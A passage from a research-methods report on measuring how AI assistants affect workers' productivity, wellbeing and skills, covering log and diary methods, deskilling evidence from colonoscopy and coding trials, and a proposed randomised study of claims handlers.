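A manager could therefore report that AI had raised output by 1,630 per cent, 180 per cent or 30 per cent, depending on which count they used. Demirer and colleagues explain the decline from one count to the next with a model in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace the other, at 0.25. This is low, so extra code is a poor replacement for the people who review it and decide what to release.

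A simplified version shows how strong the limit is. Suppose that code (*C*) and human effort (*H*) matter equally at the next stage, and that both equal 1 before AI. An elasticity of 0.25 gives an exponent of (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3, so

output = (½ × *C*⁻³ + ½ × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If human effort stays the same, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21 per cent, multiplying it by 2.8 raises output by 24 per cent, and even unlimited code would raise output by only 26 per cent. To raise output much further, the firm needs more human effort at the later stages or AI to take over some of those stages too.

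Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they studied, including Apple's and Google's app stores, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the apps' first three months. Their data leave out software that firms build for internal use, where the gains may be different.

Code review also appears to be the bottleneck in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), which covers 300 million work events, including calendar entries, at 718 firms. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. The data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for analysing engineering teams' work and checked the paper only for confidential information. Firms that buy such software may rely more than others on activity counts to manage people, so their engineers may have responded to AI in unusual ways.

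### Earlier experiments with code suggestions

Cui, Demirer and colleagues report the largest randomised evidence in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, which covers older tools that suggested code as people typed. Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company each gave a random subset of developers access to such a tool. Across all 4,867 developers, those using it completed 26 per cent more tasks, with a standard error of about 10 points, so the true effect could plausibly lie between 6 and 46 per cent.

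The range is wide even with nearly 5,000 people, which suggests that a small trial can detect little. The GitHub Copilot trial whose diaries appeared earlier ended with 64 engineers across its treatment and control groups. A standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so this trial's would be about 10.3 × √(4,867 ÷ 64), or 90 percentage points, if everything else were equal. A trial that size could easily fail to detect a doubling of output.

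Butler and colleagues compared the engineers' logs from the three-week trial with those from the six weeks before it. They found no statistically significant effect on any of six measures, which included code changes, pull requests and time spent on email. They also calculated the trial's power, the probability of detecting an effect if there was one. Power was 0.06 for code changes, 0.2 for the hours that pull requests stayed open, and 1.0 for the other four measures. These figures are hard to interpret because Butler and colleagues do not state how large an effect they assumed.

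The trial was also short, so its null result is weak evidence that Copilot changed nothing.

### Feeling faster and being faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) compared developers' impressions of their speed with the time their tasks took. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for five years on average, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had made them 20 per cent faster, according to *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*, Complex Systems' interview with the lead researcher. At those rates, a task that took an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes with it but feel like about 50.

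The slowdown finding is out of date. METR (2026), which ran the trial, repeated it from August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. This time, AI shortened tasks by an estimated 18 per cent for developers from the first trial and by 4 per cent for new recruits, though chance could explain either figure. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because some developers refused to join if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants also said they withheld tasks they didn't want to do without it.

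METR has since tried comparing people who use different AI models, so that no one has to give up AI. In its pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

The developers' mistake still matters for anyone who measures productivity with a questionnaire. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and the value of the work. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. People can be much faster at tasks that were hardly worth doing, such as building a dashboard nobody needed. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group.

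People don't always overestimate their speed. In another exercise, METR (2026) used logs to estimate how much time seven of its staff had saved with Claude Code, a coding agent, in January 2026. Several of them also estimated their own savings for a few days, and all of these estimates were lower than the ones from the logs. But the logs record only how long the work took with AI, so an AI model estimated how long it would have taken without AI. METR considers the resulting savings an upper limit.

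Answers to the evening diary question "How productive were you today?" are best treated as reports of a feeling. Feeling productive is part of a good working day, and the ratings from the students in Munich and the developers at SAP are useful evidence of that feeling, but they can't show how much anyone produced.

### What a log can show about a working day

Brandebusemeyer and colleagues note that little research connects productivity gains with how developers experience their work. Logs can help connect the two because they record some conditions that affect wellbeing, such as long hours, evening work and interruptions.

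He and colleagues used the times of commits, pull requests and reviews to estimate working time. Between early 2025 and April 2026, developers' active days rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month, and the share of their activity outside their usual hours rose from 7 to 11 per cent. Starting to use AI lengthened the time between a developer's first and last recorded actions of the day by about 40 minutes, from 4.7 hours.

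The 40 minutes may not be extra work at all. Suppose a developer works for eight hours and leaves *n* records at random moments. The average gap between the first and last is

8 × (*n* − 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) hours

With four records the gap is 4.8 hours, and with five it is 5.3. The extra record makes her appear to work half an hour longer, although she still works eight hours. He and colleagues warn that this effect makes their measures exaggerate any increase in hours.

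The rise in the share of activity outside usual hours is better evidence, since extra records spread evenly through the same day would not raise it. AI agents that commit code overnight probably don't explain the rise, because the results were similar when the researchers counted only pull requests and reviews, which agents there did not author. But "usual hours" meant each developer's hours in 2024, so a developer who now starts and finishes later would also seem to work more in the evening.

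METR's logs contain a more extreme case. One staff member used Claude Code on 26 days in January 2026, for an average of 11.3 hours a day. The month had 22 weekdays, so at least four of those days fell on a weekend. An employer who cares about burnout would want to know this, and the log shows it without anyone having to complain, but it can't show whether the person was exhausted or enjoying the work.

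Logs have similar limits as measures of autonomy and skill. Marta's log can show how often she changes a draft, but not whether she feels free to change it. It can also show how rarely she writes a letter herself, but not how well she would write one now.

Logs and people's impressions can differ on how fragmented their attention is. Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with AI*, analysed about 152 million events recorded over two years in the code editors of 800 developers, half of whom used an AI assistant. The AI users wrote much more code, deleted much more, and switched context more often. In a separate survey, 62 professionals who used AI reported higher productivity but little change in anything else.

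The developers may not have noticed that their work had become more fragmented, which would be a serious problem for any questionnaire about it. But the survey and the logs came from separate samples. Only 67 of the 1,231 people invited completed the survey, and they may have had steadier working days than the developers in the logs. The survey and the logs also measured different things. The survey asked about switching between "different tasks or thought processes", whereas an editor's log can record only what happens in and around the editor. A developer who leaves the editor to ask an AI assistant about the same bug has changed windows, but may feel that she never left the task.

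JetBrains, which makes the editor and sells an AI assistant, supplied the data and employed most of the researchers. Sergeyuk and colleagues' result is easier to believe because it is awkward for a company with an interest in good news about AI. To find out whether people overlook fragmentation, a researcher would need to survey the developers whose logs show it, on the days the logs cover.

### Using a log to date AI-assisted episodes

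METR's analysis of its staff suggests how to combine a log with a diary. The researcher divided each day into ten-minute windows and counted a window as time with AI if the person had typed at least one message to Claude Code in it. Each window counted once, even if the person was running three agents at the time. The data came from 5,305 transcripts, and staff members' averages ranged from 1.3 to 11.3 hours with the agent on the days they used it.

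Take the developer from the section on experience sampling, whose agent works from nine until one while she gives it an hour of attention.

| Time | What she is doing | Minutes the method counts |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00–9:20 | Typing instructions to the agent | 20 |
| 9:20–9:30 | Waiting for it | 0 |
| 9:30–12:00 | Meetings and her own code, while the agent runs | 0 |
| 12:00–12:30 | Checking its work, then typing one correction at 12:25 | 10 |
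| 12:30–13:00 | Her own code, while the agent runs | 0 |

The method counts 30 minutes of AI-assisted work, half the true amount, because she types nothing while she waits or reads. A log of when the agent was running would show four hours. Ten-minute windows can also overstate the time, for instance when somebody types "yes" once and returns to other work. A researcher who has both the window-based figure and the agent's running time can at least tell that the true amount probably lies between them.

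The developer can supply what the log missed. That evening, the researcher can show her a list of the day's episodes with the times already filled in and ask her to correct them. She would extend the 12:20 entry back to noon, because she remembers reading the agent's code in those 20 minutes. Then she rates how she felt in each episode, as in day reconstruction.

In day reconstruction, people misremember which episodes involved AI, and filling in the times corrects much of the resulting error. It doesn't correct memories of how the episodes felt, so she should rate her feelings the same evening. The list should name episodes by task, such as "billing page, 9:00 to 9:20", and include the ones without AI. If it labelled some of them "AI", her opinion of AI could affect her ratings.

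At the end of the day or the next morning, METR's staff answered a single question about how many times faster they had worked with Claude Code. A researcher could ask about tension and choice at the same time with little extra effort.

But a log covers only the tools it monitors. At the company studied by He and colleagues, the logs showed no AI use for 113 developers, but 36 of them had submitted at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-written. An analysis based only on the logs would count those developers' AI-assisted days as days without AI. The evening form therefore has to ask whether the participant used any other AI tool that day, and when.

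## Tests of skill when the AI is taken away

Someone has to take the assistant away and mark what Marta writes to find out how well she can now write a letter on her own. Her own opinion is a poor substitute. Her letters go out on time and few customers complain, so she would not notice if she could no longer manage alone. She could lose much of her skill and still report feeling calm and capable at every survey prompt.

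### Why people may not notice

People who give up a task altogether know they are out of practice. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* that AI assistance can hide a loss of skill, because people keep doing the task and stop exercising only parts of it. A surgeon whose AI assistant suggests the technique and points out the landmarks still operates every week, and the operations still succeed, so she may never consider how she would do without it.

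In 2024 Macnamara and colleagues knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skills, so they drew on evidence about autopilots. They describe a study in which Casner and colleagues tested pilots who had learned to fly by hand but had spent most of their careers flying with a lot of automation. The pilots' skills at scanning the instruments and handling the controls were rusty but largely intact. They had become much worse at keeping track of where the aircraft was, remembering the next step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots who judged their skills by how the controls felt would probably have missed this decline.

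*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, published in 2026, has a definition of deskilling that researchers can test:

skilling effect = score without AI after a period of using it − score without AI if the person had never used it

A negative effect is deskilling and a positive one is upskilling. Some invented scores for decision letters show why the second term matters.

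| | Before the assistant | Without it, a year later | A year later, had they never used it | Skilling effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomas | 50 | 60 | 75 | −15 |
| Marta | 80 | 76 | 77 | −1 |

Tomas has improved and would truthfully say so, but his score is 15 points lower than it would have been without the assistant. Marta's score fell by four points, but it would have fallen by three anyway, perhaps because the firm's policies changed. Researchers can't observe the third column for someone who used the assistant, so they have to estimate it from a comparison group, ideally one chosen at random.

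### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

The most discussed evidence from working life comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. In late 2021 they introduced an AI system that detects possible polyps during a colonoscopy, and doctors then had it for some examinations and not for others. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

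The rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, sets out the main objections to the design. The two groups of patients differed, with women making up 62 per cent of the first and 55 per cent of the second. This can't explain the fall, because doctors find adenomas more often in men and the rate should therefore have risen, but unrecorded differences might. Zhou also notes that the paper leaves unclear whether all the later patients without AI were assigned to that group at random. If doctors could switch the system on for patients who worried them, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas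 to find.

Budzyń and colleagues also didn't report how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the instrument. A doctor who has grown bored with unassisted examinations and hurries through them will find less without having lost any skill. Patients would be no better off than if the doctor had lost skill, but the remedy would be different.

Another objection, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) repeats, is that two other measures did not decline significantly. That would be odd if the doctors had lost skill, but the objection is weaker than it looks. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about 20 per cent. This is almost the same relative fall as in the detection rate, though the estimate was less certain. The number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed level, at 0.062 and 0.063, but the margin of error was about 0.03 either way, so the study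 could easily have missed a 20 per cent fall.

The lack of a comparison group is the more serious problem. The study compares roughly an autumn with a winter in one country, and every centre had the system for at least part of that time.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

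| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was detectably better or worse after the AI was removed. An experienced doctor's odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times their starting level (plausible range 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 is just below that range, but its own range, 0.53 to 0.89, overlaps with it.

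Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, but the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss may fade once people go back to working alone. The Norwegian trial also didn't count small polyps, whereas the Polish study counted them if they were adenomas. The experienced Norwegians found no more with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it.

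The result for the less experienced doctors is harder to interpret. On average they were 17 months further into the study in the last phase than in the first, long enough for trainees to improve considerably without any AI. If they should have improved and didn't, they are in Tomas's position. Pedersen and colleagues found no effect of elapsed time on detection, which is evidence against that explanation, but time and phase were so closely correlated that the analysis could hardly separate their effects.

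They raise the same problem with a study by Okumura and colleagues, which found that doctors' detection rates without AI held steady over three years and that the doctors who were best at detection kept improving. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, calls it "a reassuring signal". So far, one study suggests that doctors find less on days without AI, and nobody has shown a lasting loss.

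### Learning with an assistant

The colonoscopy studies mostly concern existing skills, but Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether AI keeps people from learning a new one. They recruited 52 developers who wrote Python every week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, using instructions and web search. A random half also had a chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and the ideas behind the library.

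Developers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point test than those who had not. The paper reports this as 17 per cent, though it is about 15 per cent of the total marks. The AI group was not reliably faster. The group without AI did better even though four of its 26 members ran out of time on the second task. A typical developer without AI ran into three errors while working, compared with one for a typical developer with AI. The gap in scores was widest on the questions about finding errors. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools and had nothing to gain from this result.

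The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

| What they did with the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it check and repair their code again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
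| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may simply have been quicker learners. But a diary with only the question "Did you use AI today?" would have put people who scored 24 per cent in the same category as people who scored 86.

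Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar divide in randomised trials with 1,222 people. In the trial with the cleanest design, 585 people solved three easy fraction problems, then eleven more with or without an AI assistant, then three with no assistant. People who had been given the assistant solved 71 per cent of the last three problems, compared with 77 per cent for the others. Among those given the assistant, people who said they had mainly asked it for answers solved 65 per cent, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent.

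People are unlikely to forget how to subtract fractions in a quarter of an hour. The people without AI had just had more practice, and those with it may have been reluctant to make an effort after being given answers. Their pay did not depend on solving the problems. A test given straight after the AI is taken away measures willingness to try as well as skill, and the Polish doctors' results could reflect both. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) also reports that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone.

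Other trials found no loss of skill, or even a gain. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave consultants ChatGPT and trained them to use it for data science tasks outside their expertise. The consultants did better than a control group on all three tasks, but afterwards they were no better at answering technical questions without ChatGPT. They had apparently learned nothing lasting, though they had no data science expertise to lose.

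*When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high-school students. A chatbot that supplied answers raised students' scores in mathematics practice by 48 per cent, but they did 17 per cent worse than other students in an exam without it. A tutor that made students work through the problems raised practice scores by 127 per cent and did not lower their exam scores. Tsipursky also cites a field study which suggests that inexperienced employees kept what they had learned with AI's help. The effect on skill seems to depend more on how people use AI than on whether they have it.

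### Feeling competent and being competent

Both of Shen and Tamkin's groups said they had enjoyed the work, so a question about enjoyment would not have revealed the difference in learning. The developers without AI did report learning more, which suggests that a question about learning might have revealed it. But they answered after the quiz, when they had just found out how much they knew. Marta takes no quiz before filling in her evening diary. Shao and colleagues' participants reported gaining more knowledge on days when they used AI frequently, but as far as the published results show, they took no quiz first either.

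Confidence can also fall while skill stays the same. In the experiment that Penn State describes, about 270 professionals completed a writing task by hand, by developing their own ideas with AI, or by copying and pasting its answer. Compared with those who wrote by hand, those who pasted reported nearly 20 per cent less ownership of the result, found the work nearly 10 per cent less meaningful, and were nearly 10 per cent less confident that they could do such a task without AI. People who developed their own ideas with AI hardly differed from those who wrote by hand.

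The lower confidence and sense of meaning lasted through a second task, which everybody wrote by hand. But the experiment took 20 to 30 minutes, far too short a time for anybody to become a worse writer, and all the results Penn State reports are self-ratings. Among those who pasted, enjoyment and satisfaction rose by up to 29 per cent after the first task. A diary kept that day would have recorded a pleasant task and a less confident worker, but not how well she could write.

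Macnamara and colleagues worry that people will overrate themselves, but the participants in this experiment may have underrated themselves. Because the error can run in either direction, a researcher can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from everyone's answer. The survey of 1,923 adults in The Star's *Office workers who rely on AI jeopardise self-belief and originality* (2026) is hard to interpret for the same reason. People who relied on AI reported less confidence in their own reasoning, and they may have been right about themselves or only discouraged.

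Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld (2026) surveyed 403 professional writers for *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI*. Because writers might not notice their own skills declining, the survey asked about skill maintenance, meaning what they did to keep in practice. Writers who saw AI as a rival reported more maintenance. Those who saw it mainly as a collaborator reported less maintenance but higher productivity and satisfaction. Those who saw it as both reported plenty of maintenance and high productivity, with somewhat lower satisfaction. An employer who tracked only satisfaction would probably see the best scores among the writers doing least to stay in practice.

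The paper's summary refers to "long-term skill deterioration" among the collaborators. The survey can't show this, because the writers answered it only once and nobody tested their writing.

### Asking about practice

Smokers can't report the state of their lungs, but they can say how many cigarettes they smoked today. Medical researchers call the cigarette count an exposure measure. Marta's evening reports of what she wrote herself are also exposure measures.

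Such reports could fill a gap that *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) identifies. Usage logs cover huge numbers of people but don't record whether they are learning, while experiments measure learning in far fewer people. A firm could ask all its handlers about practice every evening and test only some of them.

| Question in the evening diary | What it records | What to check it against |
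|---|---|---|
| How many letters did you write from a blank page today? | Practice at writing | The log of drafts |
| For how many files did you decide the outcome before reading the assistant's draft? | Practice at judging | The times in the log, for a sample of files |
| In the last draft you approved, what did you check: nothing, the wording, the facts or the policy terms? | Checking | Errors that the researcher has planted |
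| Could you have written that letter alone? | Felt competence | A letter written alone |

The first two questions count pieces of work, because time is a poor measure of practice. In *Layer-sensitive cognitive offloading in generative AI-assisted writing*, people who collaborated freely with AI spent 18 per cent less time drafting than people whose use of it was limited, but their own share of the text was 28 per cent smaller. Typing is also a poor measure. Shen and Tamkin found that developers who retyped the AI's code scored no higher than those who pasted it.

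Time spent checking is particularly ambiguous. If Marta spends half an hour on one draft, she could be working through the policy carefully, or she could no longer remember it well enough to be quick. The third question is therefore about what she checked.

The fourth question is useful mainly because a researcher can compare the respondent's answer with what happens when she writes the letter alone. It doesn't measure exposure.

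### Checking the answers against short tests

The researcher should first check whether people report their AI use accurately. Liu and colleagues did this at the end of their second trial by comparing people's reports with the log. Of the 37 people who said they had not used the assistant, 84 per cent had sent it no messages. Marta's count of letters written from a blank page needs the same check against the log.

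*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes following teams whose work has answers that can be checked independently, or into which researchers can plant errors. The researchers would measure expertise before the AI arrives, record reliance and practice while people use it, and then remove it and count the errors they still catch. Claims handling would suit this design. Marta could spend half an hour looking for ten planted errors, such as a misread exclusion, in invented files. She could then write one letter from scratch, and a senior colleague would mark it without knowing who wrote it.

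With scores from before the assistant and from some months later, the researcher can estimate

later score = *a* + *b* × earlier score + *c* × letters written alone per week + remainder

The number *c* is how many points higher the later score is for each extra letter a handler writes alone per week, among handlers who started with equal scores. If *c* is close to zero, the diary question doesn't measure the kind of practice that matters, or the skill doesn't fade that fast. But handlers who enjoy writing will write more letters alone and may also be improving for other reasons, which would inflate *c*. A firm can avoid this by randomly choosing which handlers spend one morning a week without the assistant.

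One person's score on a short test is very uncertain. Suppose Marta would catch 70 per cent of errors in the long run. On a test with ten errors, luck alone can move her score by about 28 percentage points either way, and the change between two such tests by about 40. For the average change across 150 handlers, the margin is about 3 points. The Polish study had the same problem. It had about 34 later examinations per doctor, too few to tell which of the 19 doctors had got worse. Short tests can show whether a diary question works for a group, but if a firm used them to judge individual handlers, the results would mostly reflect luck.

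It would also give them a reason to cheat. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after explicit warnings. This stopped only when the researchers moved to another recruitment platform and recorded participants' screens. The tests also need to separate skill from effort. A warm-up file would help, as would counting skipped questions separately from wrong answers. Handlers should get the sets of files in different orders, so that an easy second set doesn't look like improvement.

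To check the question about felt competence, the researcher can ask Marta before the test how many of the ten errors she expects to find. If she expects eight and finds five, she has overestimated by three. If most handlers overestimate by about three, whether or not they still write letters, the researcher can correct for it. But if those who still write letters overestimate by one and those who don't by four, the question is least accurate for the people it is supposed to identify, and only the test can identify them.

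### Skills that people can afford to lose

A lower score isn't always a harm. Macnamara and colleagues accept that if an AI assistant became nearly perfect in nearly all circumstances, people might not need to keep up the skill it replaced. Shen and Tamkin made a similar judgement when they wrote their quiz. They left out questions on writing code, since anyone can fix a syntax error with a quick search, and kept those on finding errors and understanding code, which people need in order to supervise an AI system.

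Marta can safely forget the firm's standard opening paragraph. But if she stops noticing when the assistant misreads an exclusion, customers will lose money for as long as it makes that mistake and she is the person meant to catch it. A single score for both skills can't show which one she has lost, so the researcher should score them separately.

How much a loss matters also depends on how often people work without the AI. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 36.7 to 44.7 per cent. If AI added those 8 points whenever it was on, and using it took 6 points off whenever it was off, as in Poland, patients as a whole would be better off as long as doctors used it in more than 43 per cent of colonoscopies (6 ÷ 14). But the benefit is disputed, and at Zhou's own hospital doctors found adenomas no more often with AI than without. Budzyń and colleagues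 also say earlier trials may have overstated the benefit, because doctors used to AI may have done worse than before in the examinations without it.

The firm and the worker may disagree about which skills are worth keeping. If the firm never again needs anyone to write a letter unaided, it loses nothing when Marta forgets how, but she may lose the chance of a job with an insurer that still needs that skill. Somebody should therefore write down which skills matter, and to whom, before the first test, because a firm that decides after seeing the results can dismiss any lost skill as unnecessary.

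## A study design that combines the measures

Suppose Marta's firm had planned a study before it introduced the AI assistant, and 400 claims handlers in 40 teams of ten had agreed to take part. The researchers want to know how a day with the assistant feels compared with a day without it, and how six months of use affects handlers' skill and their opinion of the job. Mood can change overnight, so they can study it by switching the assistant on and off for the same person. Skill changes too slowly for that, so they also need handlers who don't have the assistant yet.

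### The study month by month

At the start, the researchers draw lots to decide which 20 teams get the assistant straight away and which 20 wait six months.

| When | What the handlers do | Who has the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Month before the rollout | General survey, skill test, ten working days of prompts and diaries | Nobody |
| Month 1 | Early teams learn the tool; skill test | Early teams |
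| Month 2 | Ten working days of prompts and diaries; skill test | Early teams, but only on days when a handler's lot allows it |
| Months 3 to 5 | A skill test each month | Early teams |
| Month 6 | Ten working days of prompts and diaries; skill test; general survey | Early teams, again by daily lot |
| Month 7 | Nothing further | Everybody |

Sonnentag and colleagues call this a measurement burst design, in which researchers question people intensively for a short period and repeat this weeks or months later. If the firm can't spare the time for the last burst, the general survey alone would still be useful at six months, because it could show whether the handlers whose mood suffered most from the assistant in month 2 ended up less satisfied with their jobs.

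On each day of a burst, Marta receives up to five prompts. Three arrive at random times, and the firm's software triggers up to two more shortly after she opens a letter file. Opening the assistant can't be the trigger, because she would get no triggered prompts on days without it, leaving nothing to compare. In a study of physical activity in four European countries, *Patterns of compliance with ecological momentary assessment for physical behavior in adults* (Bouchan, Cardon and colleagues, 2026), wristbands triggered some of the prompts. The data took time to reach the server, so a question about a walk could arrive up to 17 minutes after the walk had ended. With a delay like that, Marta could have finished a short letter and started a phone call, so the prompt should name the file.

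In the evening the participant fills in a diary about her workload, how much choice she had, what she wrote unaided and whether she used any other AI tool. Once a week she also reconstructs a whole working day, using a list of episodes with the times already filled in from the log. The researchers choose the day at random so that she doesn't pick the one she remembers best. From the reconstruction they can calculate how much of the day was unpleasant (the U-index).

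Office workers have managed a schedule like this. *Participants' experience and adherence in repeated measurement studies among office-based workers* (Lukan, Bolliger et al., 2021) describes the Stress at Work project (STRAW), which followed 53 employees of research institutions in Belgium and Slovenia for 15 working days. Participants answered about 20 questions roughly every 90 minutes, which took about two minutes each time, and about 40 questions in the evening, which took about five minutes. They completed an average of 95 questionnaires each, or about six a day, and nobody dropped out after the initial commitment. People who work in research may have more patience with questionnaires than claims handlers do.

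At the STRAW pace, Marta would spend about 15 minutes a day on prompts and the diary, or three hours per burst if the researchers add two practice days. Reconstructing two days might take 20 minutes each. With seven one-hour skill tests and two surveys, the total would be 18 to 19 hours over seven months. The firm would have to count this as working time.

### Drawing lots each morning

In months 2 and 6, each handler in the early teams draws a lot every morning to decide whether she may use the assistant that day. The draw should come after the firm assigns the day's files. In METR's second trial, some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Marta might similarly put a difficult file aside until a day with the assistant. Her days with AI would then have the harder work, and the assistant would look worse than it is. The log can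 reveal this, because it shows how many files she postpones on each kind of day.

The firm also has to adjust its targets. If it expects 30 files a day from people with the assistant, it should go back to expecting 22 on days without it, or the study will measure the stress of an impossible target. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a similar problem at the online retailer Alibaba, which tested an AI agent on its customer-service chats. For the kinds of chat the agent could handle, Alibaba paid workers for each chat, whether the agent or the worker dealt with it.

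People who are used to AI may refuse to work without it. One of METR's developers compared doing so to crossing a city on foot when used to taking an Uber. METR also thinks that cutting its pay from $150 an hour to $50 put people off. A within-person encouragement design, which Sonnentag and colleagues recommend for workplaces, might help. Each participant agrees with the researchers beforehand which situations suit the experiment and in what share of them she will follow the random draw. Marta could exclude Thursdays, when she covers for a colleague, though the results would then not apply to her Thursdays.

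The effect of one day's condition may also carry over to the next. Suppose using the assistant makes Marta 0.3 points calmer that day but 0.1 points less calm the day after, because unaided work then feels duller.

| What the researchers do | Apparent or actual gain in calm |
|---|---|
| Alternate days strictly, with and without | 0.40 |
| Draw lots for five days in ten | About 0.31 |
| Compare using it every day with never using it | 0.20 |

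Suppose using the assistant brings a gain of 0.3 that day and a loss of 0.1 the next. If days with and without it alternate, the loss always falls on a day without it, which inflates the gap between the two kinds of day to 0.4. If the days are assigned at random, both kinds follow a day with the assistant about equally often, so the carry-over nearly cancels out. The firm probably cares most about the effect of using the assistant every day, which is 0.2 because each day brings both the gain and the loss. The researchers can estimate it by adding the effect of that day's assignment to the effect of the previous day's.

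A daily draw works for effects that last one day. If the effects build up over several days, the researchers can draw lots by the week instead, with half the handlers starting with the assistant and half without it. They would then have far fewer switches to learn from. If the assistant is part of the queue software and nobody can work without it, they can't use a daily draw and have to compare teams instead.

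### Why skill needs a lot for each team

Marta's skill on any given evening reflects months of work with and without the assistant, so the researchers can't attribute it to that morning's draw. To estimate the assistant's effect on skill, they have to rely on the random assignment of teams.

An employer may agree to random assignment, as Alibaba did in an experiment with 647 customer-service workers. After 14 days of normal work, Alibaba gave an AI agent to a randomly chosen group for 17 days in August 2024, and then to everyone the next day. That was long enough to measure chats but far too short to measure a loss of skill, and the rollout left no comparison group afterwards. Six months is a lot more to ask of an employer. But a firm that can't train 400 people at once will introduce the assistant in stages anyway, so random assignment only decides the order.

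Randomizing teams instead of individuals makes it harder for people still waiting for access to borrow a colleague's drafts. It also lowers precision, because teammates share a manager and handle similar claims, so ten of them provide less information than ten unrelated people. The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the size of the team and *r* is the correlation between teammates' scores. With teams of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so 400 handlers provide about as much information as 210 independent ones.

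Scores on the test with ten planted errors might have a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points, mostly because of chance. If individuals were randomly assigned to the two groups, the smallest difference a study of this size could reliably detect would be about 5 points. If whole teams were assigned, it would be about 7 points, such as a fall from 70 to 63 per cent of errors caught.

The study itself may also protect the skill it is meant to measure, because it gives the early teams practice without the assistant. They spend about ten days working without it because of the daily draws, and they take seven tests without it. To check for this effect, the researchers could exempt a few early teams from the draws and monthly tests, and test them only before the rollout and at six months.

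### How many people the study needs

The precision of the daily comparison depends on the number of handlers, the number of days and how much the assistant's effect varies between handlers. Raudenbush and Liu (2000), in *Statistical Power and Optimal Design for Multisite Randomized Trials*, give a formula for this in experiments run at many sites, such as clinics. The formula also applies to a daily lottery if each handler is treated as a clinic and each day as a patient.

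Suppose a handler has *T* days, with the assistant on a share *p* of them. Her own effect is her average mood on the *Tp* days with it minus her average on the *T*(1 − *p*) days without it. If *σ²* is the variance of her mood between days of the same kind, the variance of that difference is

*σ²* ÷ (*Tp*) + *σ²* ÷ (*T*(1 − *p*)) = *σ²* ÷ (*Tp*(1 − *p*))

The true effect also differs between people, with a variance of *τ²*. Averaging over *N* handlers gives

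variance of the average effect = (*τ²* + *σ²* ÷ (*Tp*(1 − *p*))) ÷ *N*

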